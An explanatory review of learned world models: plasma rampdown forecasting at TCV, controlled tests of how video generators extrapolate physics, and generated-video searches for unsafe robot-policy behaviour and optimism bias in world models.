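For the last two shots, the team raised the current from 140 to 170 kA while keeping the pressure high and the density near the limit. TCV had no rampdown data from that scenario. Before the experiment, the team used the model to design a schedule and compute the range each quantity should stay within.

Shot 82878 mostly stayed within that range, and the forecasts of stored energy and density were accurate. The plasma's shape was harder to control than expected, which caused errors in a quantity that depends on it. The plasma also dropped out of the high-confinement mode early. The shot started close to the density limit. An earlier schedule for the 140 kA plasma had handled this by delaying the cut in current, but the schedule for shot 82878 lowered the current at once and kept the Greenwald fraction roughly constant.

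Shot 82877 departed further from the forecast. One of the heating beams lost power, and a magnetic island was present when the rampdown began. The model included neither. The plasma still ended safely, and the researchers write that "fortunately" the surprises did not push it far enough to disrupt. The safe ending is evidence that the schedule had some margin, but it is little evidence of the model's accuracy, because the forecast was wrong.

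Forecasts made in advance guard against researchers adjusting a model, perhaps without noticing, until it fits a result they already know. They also guard against model exploitation, which could have produced the low tearability curves at DIII-D. At TCV, the team forecast energy and density, which instruments measure independently, and completed both the plan and the forecast before the plasma existed. The paper also includes predicted temperature and density profiles for these shots, but the team computed them afterwards, so they are weaker evidence.

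A forecast range is less informative the wider it is, because a very wide range would contain almost any result. A forecast can also be accurate about everything except the event that matters, and two shots are too few to estimate how often that happens.

### How far a 20% step goes

The step counts as extrapolation only in a loose sense. The low-current pulses in the second stage of training reached 200 kA, and the wider data set included higher currents, so 170 kA was within the range. But the data did not include a shutdown at that current with high pressure and a density near the limit. The scenario was therefore mainly an unseen combination, although some quantity that depends on all three may have gone beyond its previous range. In the lecture, Rea calls the scenario "slightly out-of-distribution".

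Two successes in two attempts also leave the true failure rate very uncertain. If it were as high as 78%, two successes would still occur about one time in twenty. Nobody ran an unoptimised rampdown at 170 kA, so the danger of the step without the method is unknown. The JET figures suggest that a step of this size can matter a great deal. If the chance of disruption had been 50%, as it was at JET's higher current, two successes would happen by luck one time in four.

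Wang and colleagues argue that a model needs to be right only slightly beyond its data, because a new tokamak will raise its performance gradually and engineers can retrain the model on each step before taking the next. Raising the current from 2 million amperes, a level at which existing machines have operated safely, to SPARC's 8.7 million would take about eight steps of 20%. The model would need only a few pulses to catch up at each step.

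This argument is persuasive for dangers that grow smoothly. If confinement gets a little worse at each step, retraining will correct the model before the error becomes serious. The argument is much less persuasive for dangers that begin at a threshold, because the data from every step below the threshold look harmless. The delivery robot could learn to carry 10 kilograms safely, then 12, then 14, without learning anything about the load at which its brakes fail. The risk also accumulates over many small steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a serious disruption, eight steps would have a 34% chance of at least one.

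The model omits some known dangers at larger machines. Rea named the absence of tungsten as its biggest limitation. TCV has carbon walls, but tungsten is a major problem for rampdowns in high-performance machines. Wang and colleagues say future models should include impurities and magnetic islands, both of which were significant causes of disruptions at JET. Hardware failures were another significant cause there, and one was among the problems that shot 82877 happened to survive.

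### After TCV

The same group has since built a broader framework, POPSIM, that combines simple physical models with learned ones, from power laws to neural networks (Wang, Keith and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Aspects of Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)*). According to an earlier abstract, *Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)*, its purpose at SPARC is to simulate between pulses and adapt the models quickly as the first data arrive. In the lecture, Rea said only that planning whole pulses this way "may be promising", and noted that the existing model had been trained only on rampdowns. The researchers have released parts of the framework as open source.

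Wang and Rea's project page, *ML-Driven Trajectory Design and Active Disruption Avoidance*, also describes plans to let a policy react in real time on existing machines such as TCV. Such a policy would be able to respond to events like the beam failure in shot 82877, which the fixed schedule could not. It would also bring back the risk that an untested policy might damage an expensive machine.

Other groups are working on related problems. Jaemin Seo, who led the DIII-D experiment, has since built a simulator that covers the start of a pulse and the move into the high-confinement mode. *TokaGrad* (Seo, 2026) makes every step of the simulation differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any setting would alter the rest of the pulse. For HL-3, a Chinese tokamak, researchers have designed a "soft landing" controller that estimates the risk of disruption in each state and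 uses reinforcement learning to find a low-risk path down. Yang (杨) explains in *磁约束核聚变装置智能化控制运行技术研究* that heading straight for the landing point may lead through unstable conditions.

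## Controlled tests of extrapolation in learned world models

Researchers can use a simple simulation to test how far a world model's predictions hold beyond its training data. They choose which speeds, sizes and objects appear in that data, hold back the rest, and compare every prediction with the true outcome. Two successful shots at TCV cannot show how far the predictions hold, because nobody can repeat a plasma hundreds of times and change one quantity at a time.

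Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran tests of this kind on video generators, which predict the future as a sequence of images. They trained their own models from scratch because a commercial generator may have been trained on internet videos of similar scenes. A correct prediction from such a generator would not show whether it had learned the physics or memorized the answer.

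The videos show coloured balls in a two-dimensional world. In the first task, a ball moves at constant speed. In the second, two balls collide head-on without losing energy, and in the third, a thrown ball falls under gravity. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generates the other 29. A program then measures the balls' speeds in the generated frames and compares them with the true speeds.

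Kang and colleagues trained networks with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The balls in these videos had speeds between 1 and 4 and radii between 0.7 and 1.5, in a world 10 units wide. The in-distribution tests used new values within these ranges. The extrapolation tests used speeds up to 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6, and radii from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 1.5 to 2.

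Within the training ranges, more data and larger networks both helped. On the constant-speed task, the average speed error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with the least data to 0.012 for the largest network with the most. That is close to the 0.010 error that the measuring program makes even on true videos.

Outside the ranges, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. The middle-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and a still larger network with 456 million parameters did no better. This was the easiest of the three tasks, because the model only had to learn that speed stays the same.

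Pretraining did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an open model trained on internet video, on the constant-speed task. Its error was 0.051 inside the training ranges and 0.908 outside them, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own middle-sized network. On the collision task, giving the model the balls' starting positions and speeds as numbers made extrapolation slightly worse, and giving them in words made it much worse.

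### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues removed a band of speeds from the middle of the training range to find out what the models had learned instead of the law. This left only balls moving at 1 to 1.25 or at 3.75 to 4. When the first three frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to generate a faster or slower ball that resembled the training data. With a narrower gap, it got most of the missing speeds right.

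The collision task gave a similar result in two dimensions. The models predicted well for unseen pairs of speeds that were surrounded by training examples, and badly for pairs outside the region those examples covered. So a world model can probably fill small gaps in its data, but it is much less dependable outside the range of that data.

In another test, the training balls moved only from left to right, at speeds between 2.5 and 4. When given a slower ball, the model generated one that moved too fast. Kang and colleagues then added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls also moved from right to left. After this change, a slow ball would occasionally reverse direction after the third frame. Adding mirrored videos would not have this effect on a model that had learned the law of inertia. They conclude that the models imitate the most similar training case.

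They then tested which features the model uses to judge similarity. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares and showed it a red square. Right after the given frames, the square turned into a ball. The same type of change happened in all 1,400 test cases, so the model was matching on colour rather than shape. Comparing the features in pairs gave the order colour, size, speed, shape, from most to least influential. For example, after training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls speed up and never changed their colour.

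Kang and colleagues suspect that the order depends on how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring an object alters nearly all its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. They tested this by replacing the square with a ring, which has to be filled in to become a ball. The model then sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring, so it no longer always preserved colour over shape.

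This order is a problem for safety because speed usually matters much more than colour in an accident. Suppose the delivery robot has driven fast only on grey carpet and has always driven slowly on the blue tiles by the staircase. If a policy proposes a fast approach over the blue tiles, a model that matches on colour before speed may wrongly predict that the robot will move slowly and be able to stop in time.

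Copying recorded outcomes can also be dangerous, even when nothing else is misleading. The robot brakes from one metre per second in half a metre. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so it needs about 1.1 metres from 1.5 metres per second. If the robot's records only go up to one metre per second and the model pulls its prediction for 1.5 metres per second back towards them, it will predict about half the true distance.

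### New combinations of familiar objects

Many rare dangers are unseen combinations of familiar elements, which may be easier to predict than situations that require extrapolation. Kang and colleagues tested such combinations using falling and colliding objects of eight types, including balls, bars and a jar. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight types, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten of these combinations for testing, and ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

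| Combinations in training | Training videos | Judged implausible, familiar combinations | Judged implausible, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations failed on 24% of the unseen ones, so network size mattered too. The number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so their effects are hard to separate. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations, and the nearly constant results on familiar combinations support that explanation.

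The first row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to learn each danger separately. The researchers chose the six combinations so that the model would see every pair of object types together at least once, but it still failed on two thirds of the new scenes.

Some of the remaining failures would matter in a safety check. In one video a grey ball vanished, and in another a ball passed through a solid bar. If an obstacle disappears from a rollout, the failure classifier has no collision to detect.

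Another kind of combination is a sequence of events. Kang and colleagues' models could sometimes join two events they had seen separately, such as a collision between two balls and a bounce off a wall. But when no training video showed the red ball bouncing, it sometimes disappeared after a collision. *Apple-π* (2026), which tested commercial and open video models, found that they generally do worse when several physical laws act in turn than when one acts alone. Each stage has to start from the position and speed at the end of the previous one, and the models often fail to carry these over. A robot that slides on a puddle and then falls down the stairs goes through two such stages.

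### When a model ignores the action

The videos above have no actions, but a policy needs a world model that responds to its choices, including choices absent from the recorded data. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four standard control tasks and eight variants of them. In Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, while in the variant Avoid-T it has to reach a goal without touching the block. The positions and actions in each variant lay within the range of the training data when checked one at a time, and only their combinations were unusual.

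The expert recordings from Push-T explain why Avoid-T is hard. Whenever the agent was far from the block, the expert moved towards it, so a model could predict the next state well without looking at the action at all. Nam and colleagues express this as

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of reaching state s′ from state s after action a, π(a | s) is the probability that the expert chose a, and the sum runs over all actions. The left side is the average result of whatever the expert usually did. A model can approach this average and have a low training error, although it has lost track of the action it was given.

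Suppose the delivery robot braked in 99 of every 100 recorded approaches to the staircase. A model that has learned only the average outcome will predict a safe stop 99% of the time, even if the proposed action is "keep going". A policy trained in that model gains nothing by braking. The dashcam models that turned real crashes into near misses may have a related problem, since most drivers in their data did something to avoid the crash.

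To see whether real models behave like this, Nam and colleagues varied the action while keeping the state fixed and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the experts had nearly always taken the same action. They point out that a small change does not prove that a prediction is wrong. But these are the places to worry about for a safety filter, because careful people behave most uniformly near danger.

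Nam and colleagues also gave some models the exact positions of all objects instead of images, to separate perception errors from prediction errors. With exact positions, planning worked as well as before, or better, in variants where the agent only moves through free space, but it got worse in every variant that involved contact with objects. Prediction errors in the contact variants were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on the original task.

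Models that worked from images degraded more, and sometimes failed even in free space. In one navigation task, their predictions became more accurate while their plans got worse. The researchers suspect that the learned latent space distorted the differences between positions that planning depends on.

### Predicting how motion changes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, tried to remove the need for extrapolation by changing what the network predicts. Their method, latent dynamics reasoning, works as follows:

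1. An encoder turns each of the first three frames into a few coordinates, roughly the position and size of each moving thing.
2. The program subtracts successive coordinates to get velocities, and subtracts successive velocities to get an acceleration. This step has nothing to learn.
3. A small network predicts only how the acceleration will change in the next step.
4. The program adds that change to the acceleration, the new acceleration to the velocity, and the new velocity to the position.
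5. A decoder moves the objects in the last given frame to their new positions, and the program returns to the third step.

If a ball is at 0, 6 and 12 in the first three frames, its velocity is 6 and its acceleration is 0. The network only has to predict no change in velocity, as it did for every slower ball in training, and the next position is 18. For a falling ball at 0, 1 and 3, the velocities are 1 and 2 and the acceleration is 1, so the next velocity is 3 and the next position is 6. In both cases the network's task is the same inside and outside the training range.

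Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on Kang and colleagues' simulator and added two tasks, bouncing balls and balls that grow or shrink as they move. The training speeds again ran from 1 to 4, and the extrapolation tests covered speeds as low as 0.05 and as high as 6. The table gives the average error in position when a single model learned all five tasks. The comparison model is a video generator of the type Kang and colleagues used.

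| Task | Video generator, inside the range | Video generator, outside | Latent dynamics reasoning, inside | Latent dynamics reasoning, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.078 | 0.615 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Thrown ball | 0.075 | 0.978 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| Collision, after impact | 0.121 | 0.431 | 0.060 | 0.112 |
| Bouncing | 0.101 | 0.780 | 0.063 | 0.107 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.087 | 0.351 | 0.041 | 0.048 |

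The improvement is large, and the model has about a twenty-sixth as many parameters as the video generator. Most of the improvement comes from the arithmetic. When the network predicted the next coordinates directly, its average error was 0.494 even inside the range, partly because it applied one task's motion to another and predicted that horizontally moving balls would move downwards.

The second and fourth steps already contain the law of inertia, which makes the constant-speed result less surprising. Collisions and bounces test learning better because the network has to produce the sudden change in motion itself. In those tasks, the error outside the range was nearly double the error inside it. The error outside the range was still only about a quarter of the video generator's after a collision, and about a seventh of the video generator's in the bouncing task.

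The advantage also depends on image size. With images of half the width and height, the gap between errors inside and outside the range was about 5 times smaller than the video generator's, rather than 28 times smaller. Each model was trained only once. Li, Liu and colleagues tested only simple simulated objects, and say that their coordinates may be too simple for richer scenes and cannot represent changes in appearance, such as a fading colour.

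### A law learned from video alone

Builders of world models may not always have to supply the laws of motion. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and had to generate 12 seconds of swinging. The training penalised only differences from the real video and used no physics equations.

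Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, the best model, Wan, misplaced the object by about 19 millimetres on average, which is less than the width of one pixel, across 400 cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or objects. It also responded correctly to most changes made to the ceiling's movement halfway through a video, such as halving or stopping the shaking.

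The researchers then tested a detail that an imitator of typical swings would probably miss. A pendulum takes slightly longer per swing when it swings further. If T₀ is the period of a tiny swing, the period of a swing that starts at angle θ (in radians) is approximately

T = T₀(1 + θ²/16).

The exact formula gives a period 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so ignoring it would have raised a model's training error very little. Five of the six models still reproduced it.

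This result may conflict less with Kang and colleagues' than it appears to. Many of the new cases lay within the training conditions or just beyond them. The rods, for example, ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 metres, compared with 0.81 to 1.51 in training. A swinging lamp also passes through many angles and speeds in a single video, while a ball in the constant-speed task shows only one speed. The pendulum data may therefore have sampled the states governed by the law much more densely, although neither team tested this explanation.

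In the same experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues also gave each model a single frame of the lamp held at 60 degrees before its release. Only Wan made it swing, in three of four attempts. In the other models, including Hunyuan, which had the second-best accuracy score on the main test, the lamp stayed where it was. When the researchers instead showed Hunyuan two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, it continued the swing with the correct longer period.

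A model can have learned a law and still not apply it because it has not inferred the object's state from the image. The usual scores did not reveal this failure. A safety filter that starts each rollout from one camera image would be vulnerable to it, and might predict that a box about to slide off a shelf will stay there. Giving the model a short history of images is an easy precaution.

In further tests on a double pendulum and a rocking block, the models learned sustained motion more faithfully than brief impacts. This is a drawback because many failure states begin with an impact.

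### Scenes that almost match but end differently

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how well models infer the state from an image. It uses 300 pairs of nearly identical images whose true futures are opposite. In one pair, a box extends over a table edge by slightly less than half its length in one image, so it stays, and by slightly more than half in the other, so it falls. Half the pairs come from a physics simulator and half from real-world scenes, many of them edited photographs. Eleven video models each continued every image, and two vision-language models judged how the generated videos ended.

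A video model passes a pair only if both videos end correctly. A model that guessed at random would pass 25% of pairs, and one that predicted the same ending for both images would pass none. No model passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs, while the best result on the real scenes was 31.3%.

Scores fell below chance because the two videos in a pair usually ended the same way, which meant at least one had to be wrong. This happened in 89% of the clearly judged simulated pairs across all the models. If the models got half of the other 11% right by luck, they would pass about 5% of the pairs.

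The higher scores on real scenes probably overstate what the models can do. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar cues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over an edge, which tend to go with a particular ending. (*Apple-π* found the opposite, with models doing worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, but it did not use matched pairs.)

A model might also pass a pair because it reacts to any change in the image. To test for this, the researchers placed objects at four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the middle two. A model should change its prediction only at the middle step, but the video models changed theirs about as often at the other two. When the researchers moved an object across the tipping point in 30 steps, the models' prediction curves were almost flat, so the models had not simply put the tipping point in the wrong place.

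The images contained the answer. A vision-language model, which answers in words rather than video, changed its prediction at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others. A coding agent that wrote programs to measure distances in the image solved 93% of the real pairs and was right on more than 99% of the positions in the 30-step test. Running a physics simulation on the agent's measurements changed fewer than 1% of the answers.

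Luo and colleagues also put the correct ending in the video models' prompts. This raised the best model's average score over real and simulated pairs from 18.3% to 73.7%, so its main problem was predicting the outcome. It still generated the wrong ending for at least one image in more than a quarter of the pairs.

Danger often depends on differences this small because safe and irrecoverable states lie next to each other. The delivery robot stops with a centimetre to spare if it brakes 51 centimetres from the top step, but falls if it brakes at 49. The camera images at those two distances are almost the same, and a world model that predicts the same outcome for both will be wrong about one of them.

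The video models failed to tell which side of a boundary a state was on, and a safety filter has to make the same decision. Ordinary training does little to correct this failure because few recorded images lie so close to a boundary, yet a policy trained for reward tends to move towards it.

One remedy is to have a program measure the important distances and pass them to the world model as numbers. The robot already does this if it has a sensor that measures its distance from the stairs. The approach requires someone to know in advance which distances matter.

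### Common rules and rare evidence

Some properties that determine what happens next can't be measured from a single image. Two balls may look the same but bounce differently, and a wet floor may look dry. A robot has to infer such properties from the events it has just observed.

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TailWorld. The model watches a demonstration in which a disc hits a movable pillar, which shows how bouncy the collision is and how the two masses compare. It must then predict a new collision in the same world from a different starting position. For each case, the researchers computed two outcomes, one under the demonstrated rule and one under the rule most common in training. Rare rules always made up 5% of the training samples, while the common rule appeared 1, 4 or 16 times as often.

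In their examples, a strong competing method called MaNGO predicted paths after the collision that were closer to those the common rule would produce than to the true ones, although the demonstration had shown the rare rule. Two large pretrained video models had far higher errors, but they are a weak comparison because the researchers did not train them on the task.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, RIFT, separates the evidence from the habit. It first learns how different rules affect motion and stores an example of each rule. After a demonstration, it calculates for each stored rule e a cost E, which is low if a rule close to that example explains the demonstration well. It then picks the rule with the lowest

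E − τ ln n,

where n is how often the rule appeared in training and τ sets how much that frequency counts. If the common rule was 16 times as frequent, the rare one wins only if its cost is lower by more than 2.8τ. For a rule that is a million times rarer, like the puddle, the difference has to exceed 13.8τ. Engineers can lower τ after training, without retraining the model.

In the two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres, compared with 0.177 for the best alternative. In three dimensions the errors were 0.099 and 0.177.

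Relying on common rules is reasonable when a demonstration is unclear, because the common rule is more likely to be right. A robot that treats every odd movement as a sign of a wet floor will rarely finish a delivery. For dangerous states, though, missing the rare rule can do far more harm than a false alarm, and an engineer can adjust τ to account for this. RIFT's training data also included examples of the rare rules, and 5% of that data is 50,000 times the puddle's frequency.

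### An economy hit by shocks

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a similar experiment in a simulated economy. Economists use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models to describe how households, firms and governments respond to events and to each other. The models' equations apply in every state, including states that have never occurred. Xu trained neural world models on data generated from these equations, then compared the neural models' predictions with those of the equations.

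In normal conditions, the learned models' errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08, measured relative to how much each quantity usually varies. A shock of five standard deviations is about as rare as the delivery robot's puddle, since a normally distributed quantity moves that far from its average only about once in 1.7 million draws. Under such shocks, the errors of the most flexible models, which resemble current transformer world models, rose to about 3 or 4. More flexible models tended to be more fragile outside their training data.

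Xu then trained the same models on the same amount of data, this time having the DSGE simulator also generate rare states and unfamiliar government policies. This roughly halved the errors under large shocks, but errors of 1.5 or 2 were still many times higher than in normal conditions.

The extra data helped much more when the government's policy changed. It cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280 when a new policy moved the economy into states missing from the old data. If the new policy only kept the economy within a narrower range, errors were already small without the extra data.

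The experiment favours the simulator because the DSGE model both generated the extra data and defined the correct answers, so it could not be wrong. A real economy, or a real wet floor, will differ from any simulator. Xu's results suggest that the simulator's details matter, since a simplified, first-order version of the same equations did not close the gap.

### When extrapolation succeeds

Building structure into a model helps when it turns an unfamiliar case into a familiar one. Latent dynamics reasoning does this for speed by working with changes in motion, and the plasma model at TCV does something similar with known equations. But the structure has to hold in the new region. If an engineer builds in the rule that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the model can predict braking at speeds absent from its training data, as long as the brakes and the floor behave as before.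 If the brakes overheat, it will make wrong predictions with high confidence.

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a world model without built-in equations can also predict accurately in new states. The condition is that each quantity in the next state depends on only a few of the present quantities, and that the training data cover all the relevant combinations of those few. The complete state may then be entirely new without any single prediction being an extrapolation.

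The reduction in data can be very large. If the delivery robot's state has six quantities with ten possible values each, there are a million combinations. If its stopping distance depends only on speed, load and how wet the floor is, the robot can learn braking from the thousand combinations of those three, all of which it can collect in an empty warehouse.

Nam and colleagues' condition also requires the model to have learned the right dependence, and the training data may not ensure that it does. If the warehouse has grey floors and the office has blue tiles, a model that matches floors by colour may never connect the two. The robot should therefore practise on floors of many colours. Wherever it is safe, it should also sometimes brake and sometimes not, so that neither colour nor habit predicts the result.

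Contact is harder to divide up in this way because its effects depend on several quantities at once and can change abruptly. A tyre grips until the force on it passes a limit, then slides, so a model trained only on stops below that limit learns nothing about sliding, even from a thousand of them.

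## Finding unsafe robot behaviour in generated video

General video generators learn from far more footage than any robot could record, so they may be able to show scenes that would be dangerous to build in a laboratory. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team turned one into a world model and used it to test finished policies rather than train them. They tested the policies first in ordinary scenes and then in scenes with a hazard, looking for harmful behaviour before trying those scenes on a real robot.

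### Turning a video generator into a world model

The generator, Veo 2, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a video remains. The standard version generates video from a text description. The team trained it further on a large set of robot recordings so that it takes the current camera image and a sequence of future arm positions and generates the frames that would follow.

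ALOHA 2 is a two-armed robot with one camera above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. Separately generated videos could show the same cup in different places, so the team tiled the four views into a single picture and trained Veo to generate them together.

The policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs one second of movement at a time. A test works as follows:

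1. The policy receives the opening images and the instruction, and chooses its next movements.
2. Veo generates the frames that those movements would produce.
3. The policy receives the generated frames in place of real camera images and chooses again.
4. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks the task as a success or a failure.

Veo receives the arm's positions as input, so it mainly has to predict how the objects react. But a blocked arm does not reach its commanded position. The world model in *ProWorld* (2026) therefore predicts the robot's state along with the video, and the policy receives the predicted state rather than its own last command.

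### Comparing the videos with real trials

The team checked Veo's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. They tested ordinary conditions with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language.

They used two scores. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, and is 1 for a perfect rising line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the predictions misorder the policies. For n policies with real success rates R, it is

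(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j),

where v(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the predictions put policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials, and the model predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. The model ranks the last two in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 10 percentage points, so each has a violation of 0.10. The best policy has none, so the mean violation is about 0.07. The correlation between real and predicted rates is about 0.79. The predictions are also 30 points too low on average, but neither measure reflects that.

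This matters because Veo's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, although it ranked the eight policies accurately. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the opposite bias in two other world models, with tasks easier in the generated videos than in reality. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) therefore considers such tests useful mainly for ranking policies.

The team then tried conditions unlike the training data. An image editor changed the overhead picture according to a written description, and another version of Veo generated the three other views to match. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team built the same scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them.

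For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would affect it least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Across these conditions, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. If the comparison has four points, one per type of edit, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 1,600 trials.

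The videos also helped diagnose the policy's failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a banana instead, and the team found that many of its failures with unfamiliar objects came from choosing a more familiar one.

### Searching for hazards

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated pairs of a table scene and a request, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, screen them. A pair passed only if it met three requirements:

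- The scene contained a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass.
- Nobody could judge the danger from the picture or the request alone.
- The request left room for a harmful choice, or a person was within the robot's reach. "Pick up the bottle" is ambiguous if one of two bottles is unsafe.

The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter can refuse those without running the policy.

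In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Editing the opening image helps a lot with the second condition, reach, because an image editor could put the delivery robot's rare puddle at the top of the stairs in every test. Whether the generated robot then slides depends on the first condition, prediction, and the controlled tests give reason to doubt that video models learn physical laws well enough. The hand and scissors cases require much less physics, because the harm depends on where the arm goes, which the policy decides and Veo receives as input. A slide on a wet floor depends on friction, which Veo would have to model correctly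 itself.

Two reproduced failures show that the search can find real dangers, but not how often it is wrong. The team does not report how many hazard scenes it generated, how many of the videos showed harm, or how many of those predictions came true on the robot. Someone would have to stage a random sample of the flagged scenes to estimate the rate of false dangers, and scenes in which the video showed nothing wrong to estimate the rate of missed ones.

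The search also covers only hazards that a language model recognises. If nobody has described a danger, the screening step will probably discard it. The edits change only the start of the scene, but some hazards appear later. In the *LEASH* (2026) test set, for example, a cat jumps into a laundry basket as a robot is putting a dumbbell into it. Eight seconds of video is too short to show slow harms, such as plastic melting on a stove.

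Veo has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object spontaneously appeared beside the gripper. A generated video can cause a false alarm if it adds an object, or hide a collision if it leaves one out.

Predicting too little success can cause a video model to miss dangers. The robot has to close the laptop competently to crush the scissors, so if the generated arm fumbles the lid, the video shows no danger. Veo's developers also removed unsafe content from its original training data, which is sensible for a public product but may have left the model with fewer examples of accidents.

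### Failures that turn into successes

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since measured how often world models show an action succeeding when it would fail in reality, an error they call optimism bias. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip, and found the bias across the 12 model configurations they tested. Its size is uncertain because their pilot study gives one video generator a rate of 62% in the text and 36% in a table.

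A likely cause is that robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, just as driving logs contain few crashes. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models on clips that included misaligned and badly timed grasps, in which the object gets pushed, tilts or slips. The models' errors in predicting the object's motion were at most 10.4% lower than those of a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two models did worse than the baseline.

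Researchers cut one model's error by 28% by training it on 25,600 clips of simulated grasping, nearly half of them from failed attempts, and adding training signals for contact and surface motion. This also slightly improved image quality on videos of real failures, but the researchers did not measure whether the model got the real outcomes right.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on a real robot in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took recordings of an arm successfully moving a cup, changed the actions from some point onwards, and ran the changed actions on the arm to see which ones failed. They then compared each predicted ending with recorded images of the real success and the real failure. A model trained further on successes alone predicted an ending closer to the success than to the failure in 27 of 30 failing cases. Adding 90 verified failures to the training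 data reduced this to 10 of 30.

This count depends partly on the automatic measure, which found more successes than human judges did. Three people judged videos of the first 15 failing cases without knowing which model had made each one. They saw success in 8 of the videos from a model trained only on successes, compared with 13 by the automatic measure. They saw success in none of the retrained model's videos, compared with 6 by the automatic measure.

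Training on failures can also make a model too pessimistic. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xu and colleagues' model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. On another set of tasks it missed only 2.5% of failures but wrongly predicted failure for 99% of successes, so a hazard search using it would flag almost every scene.

### Why a good ranking can hide bad predictions

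These results seem to conflict with some very high correlations. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model that had also learned from failures predicted the real success rates of six policies over 540 evaluations with a correlation of 0.98. (The model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies did not have to react to generated images.)

A success rate is an average, so errors on individual runs can cancel out. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 100 scenes and a world model also predicts 30 failures, but in different scenes. The predicted success rate is correct, but the model is useless for finding the dangerous scenes.

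Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *WorldFailBench* by running the same policies in a physics simulator and in seven world models. They labelled each failure by type and by the stage at which it happened. They also ran the simulator twice to see how consistent its results were. The table gives the correlations across five policies for the world model that best predicted success rates.

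| What the researchers compared | Best world model | Simulator, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Type of failure | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Stage of failure | 0.05 | 0.90 |

They also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. When they turned a bottle by 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs, 95% of the predictions understated the change in success rate. The researchers chose the pairs because that change was large, which left more room to understate it than to overstate it, but the average errors were still about 50 points or more.

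This is a serious problem for a hazard search, which must identify exactly when a harmless scene becomes dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested two tasks on a real humanoid robot over 400 runs. The best models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by about 9 points on average, and the worst models' by 24. The researchers did not repeat the bottle-turning type of test on the real robot.

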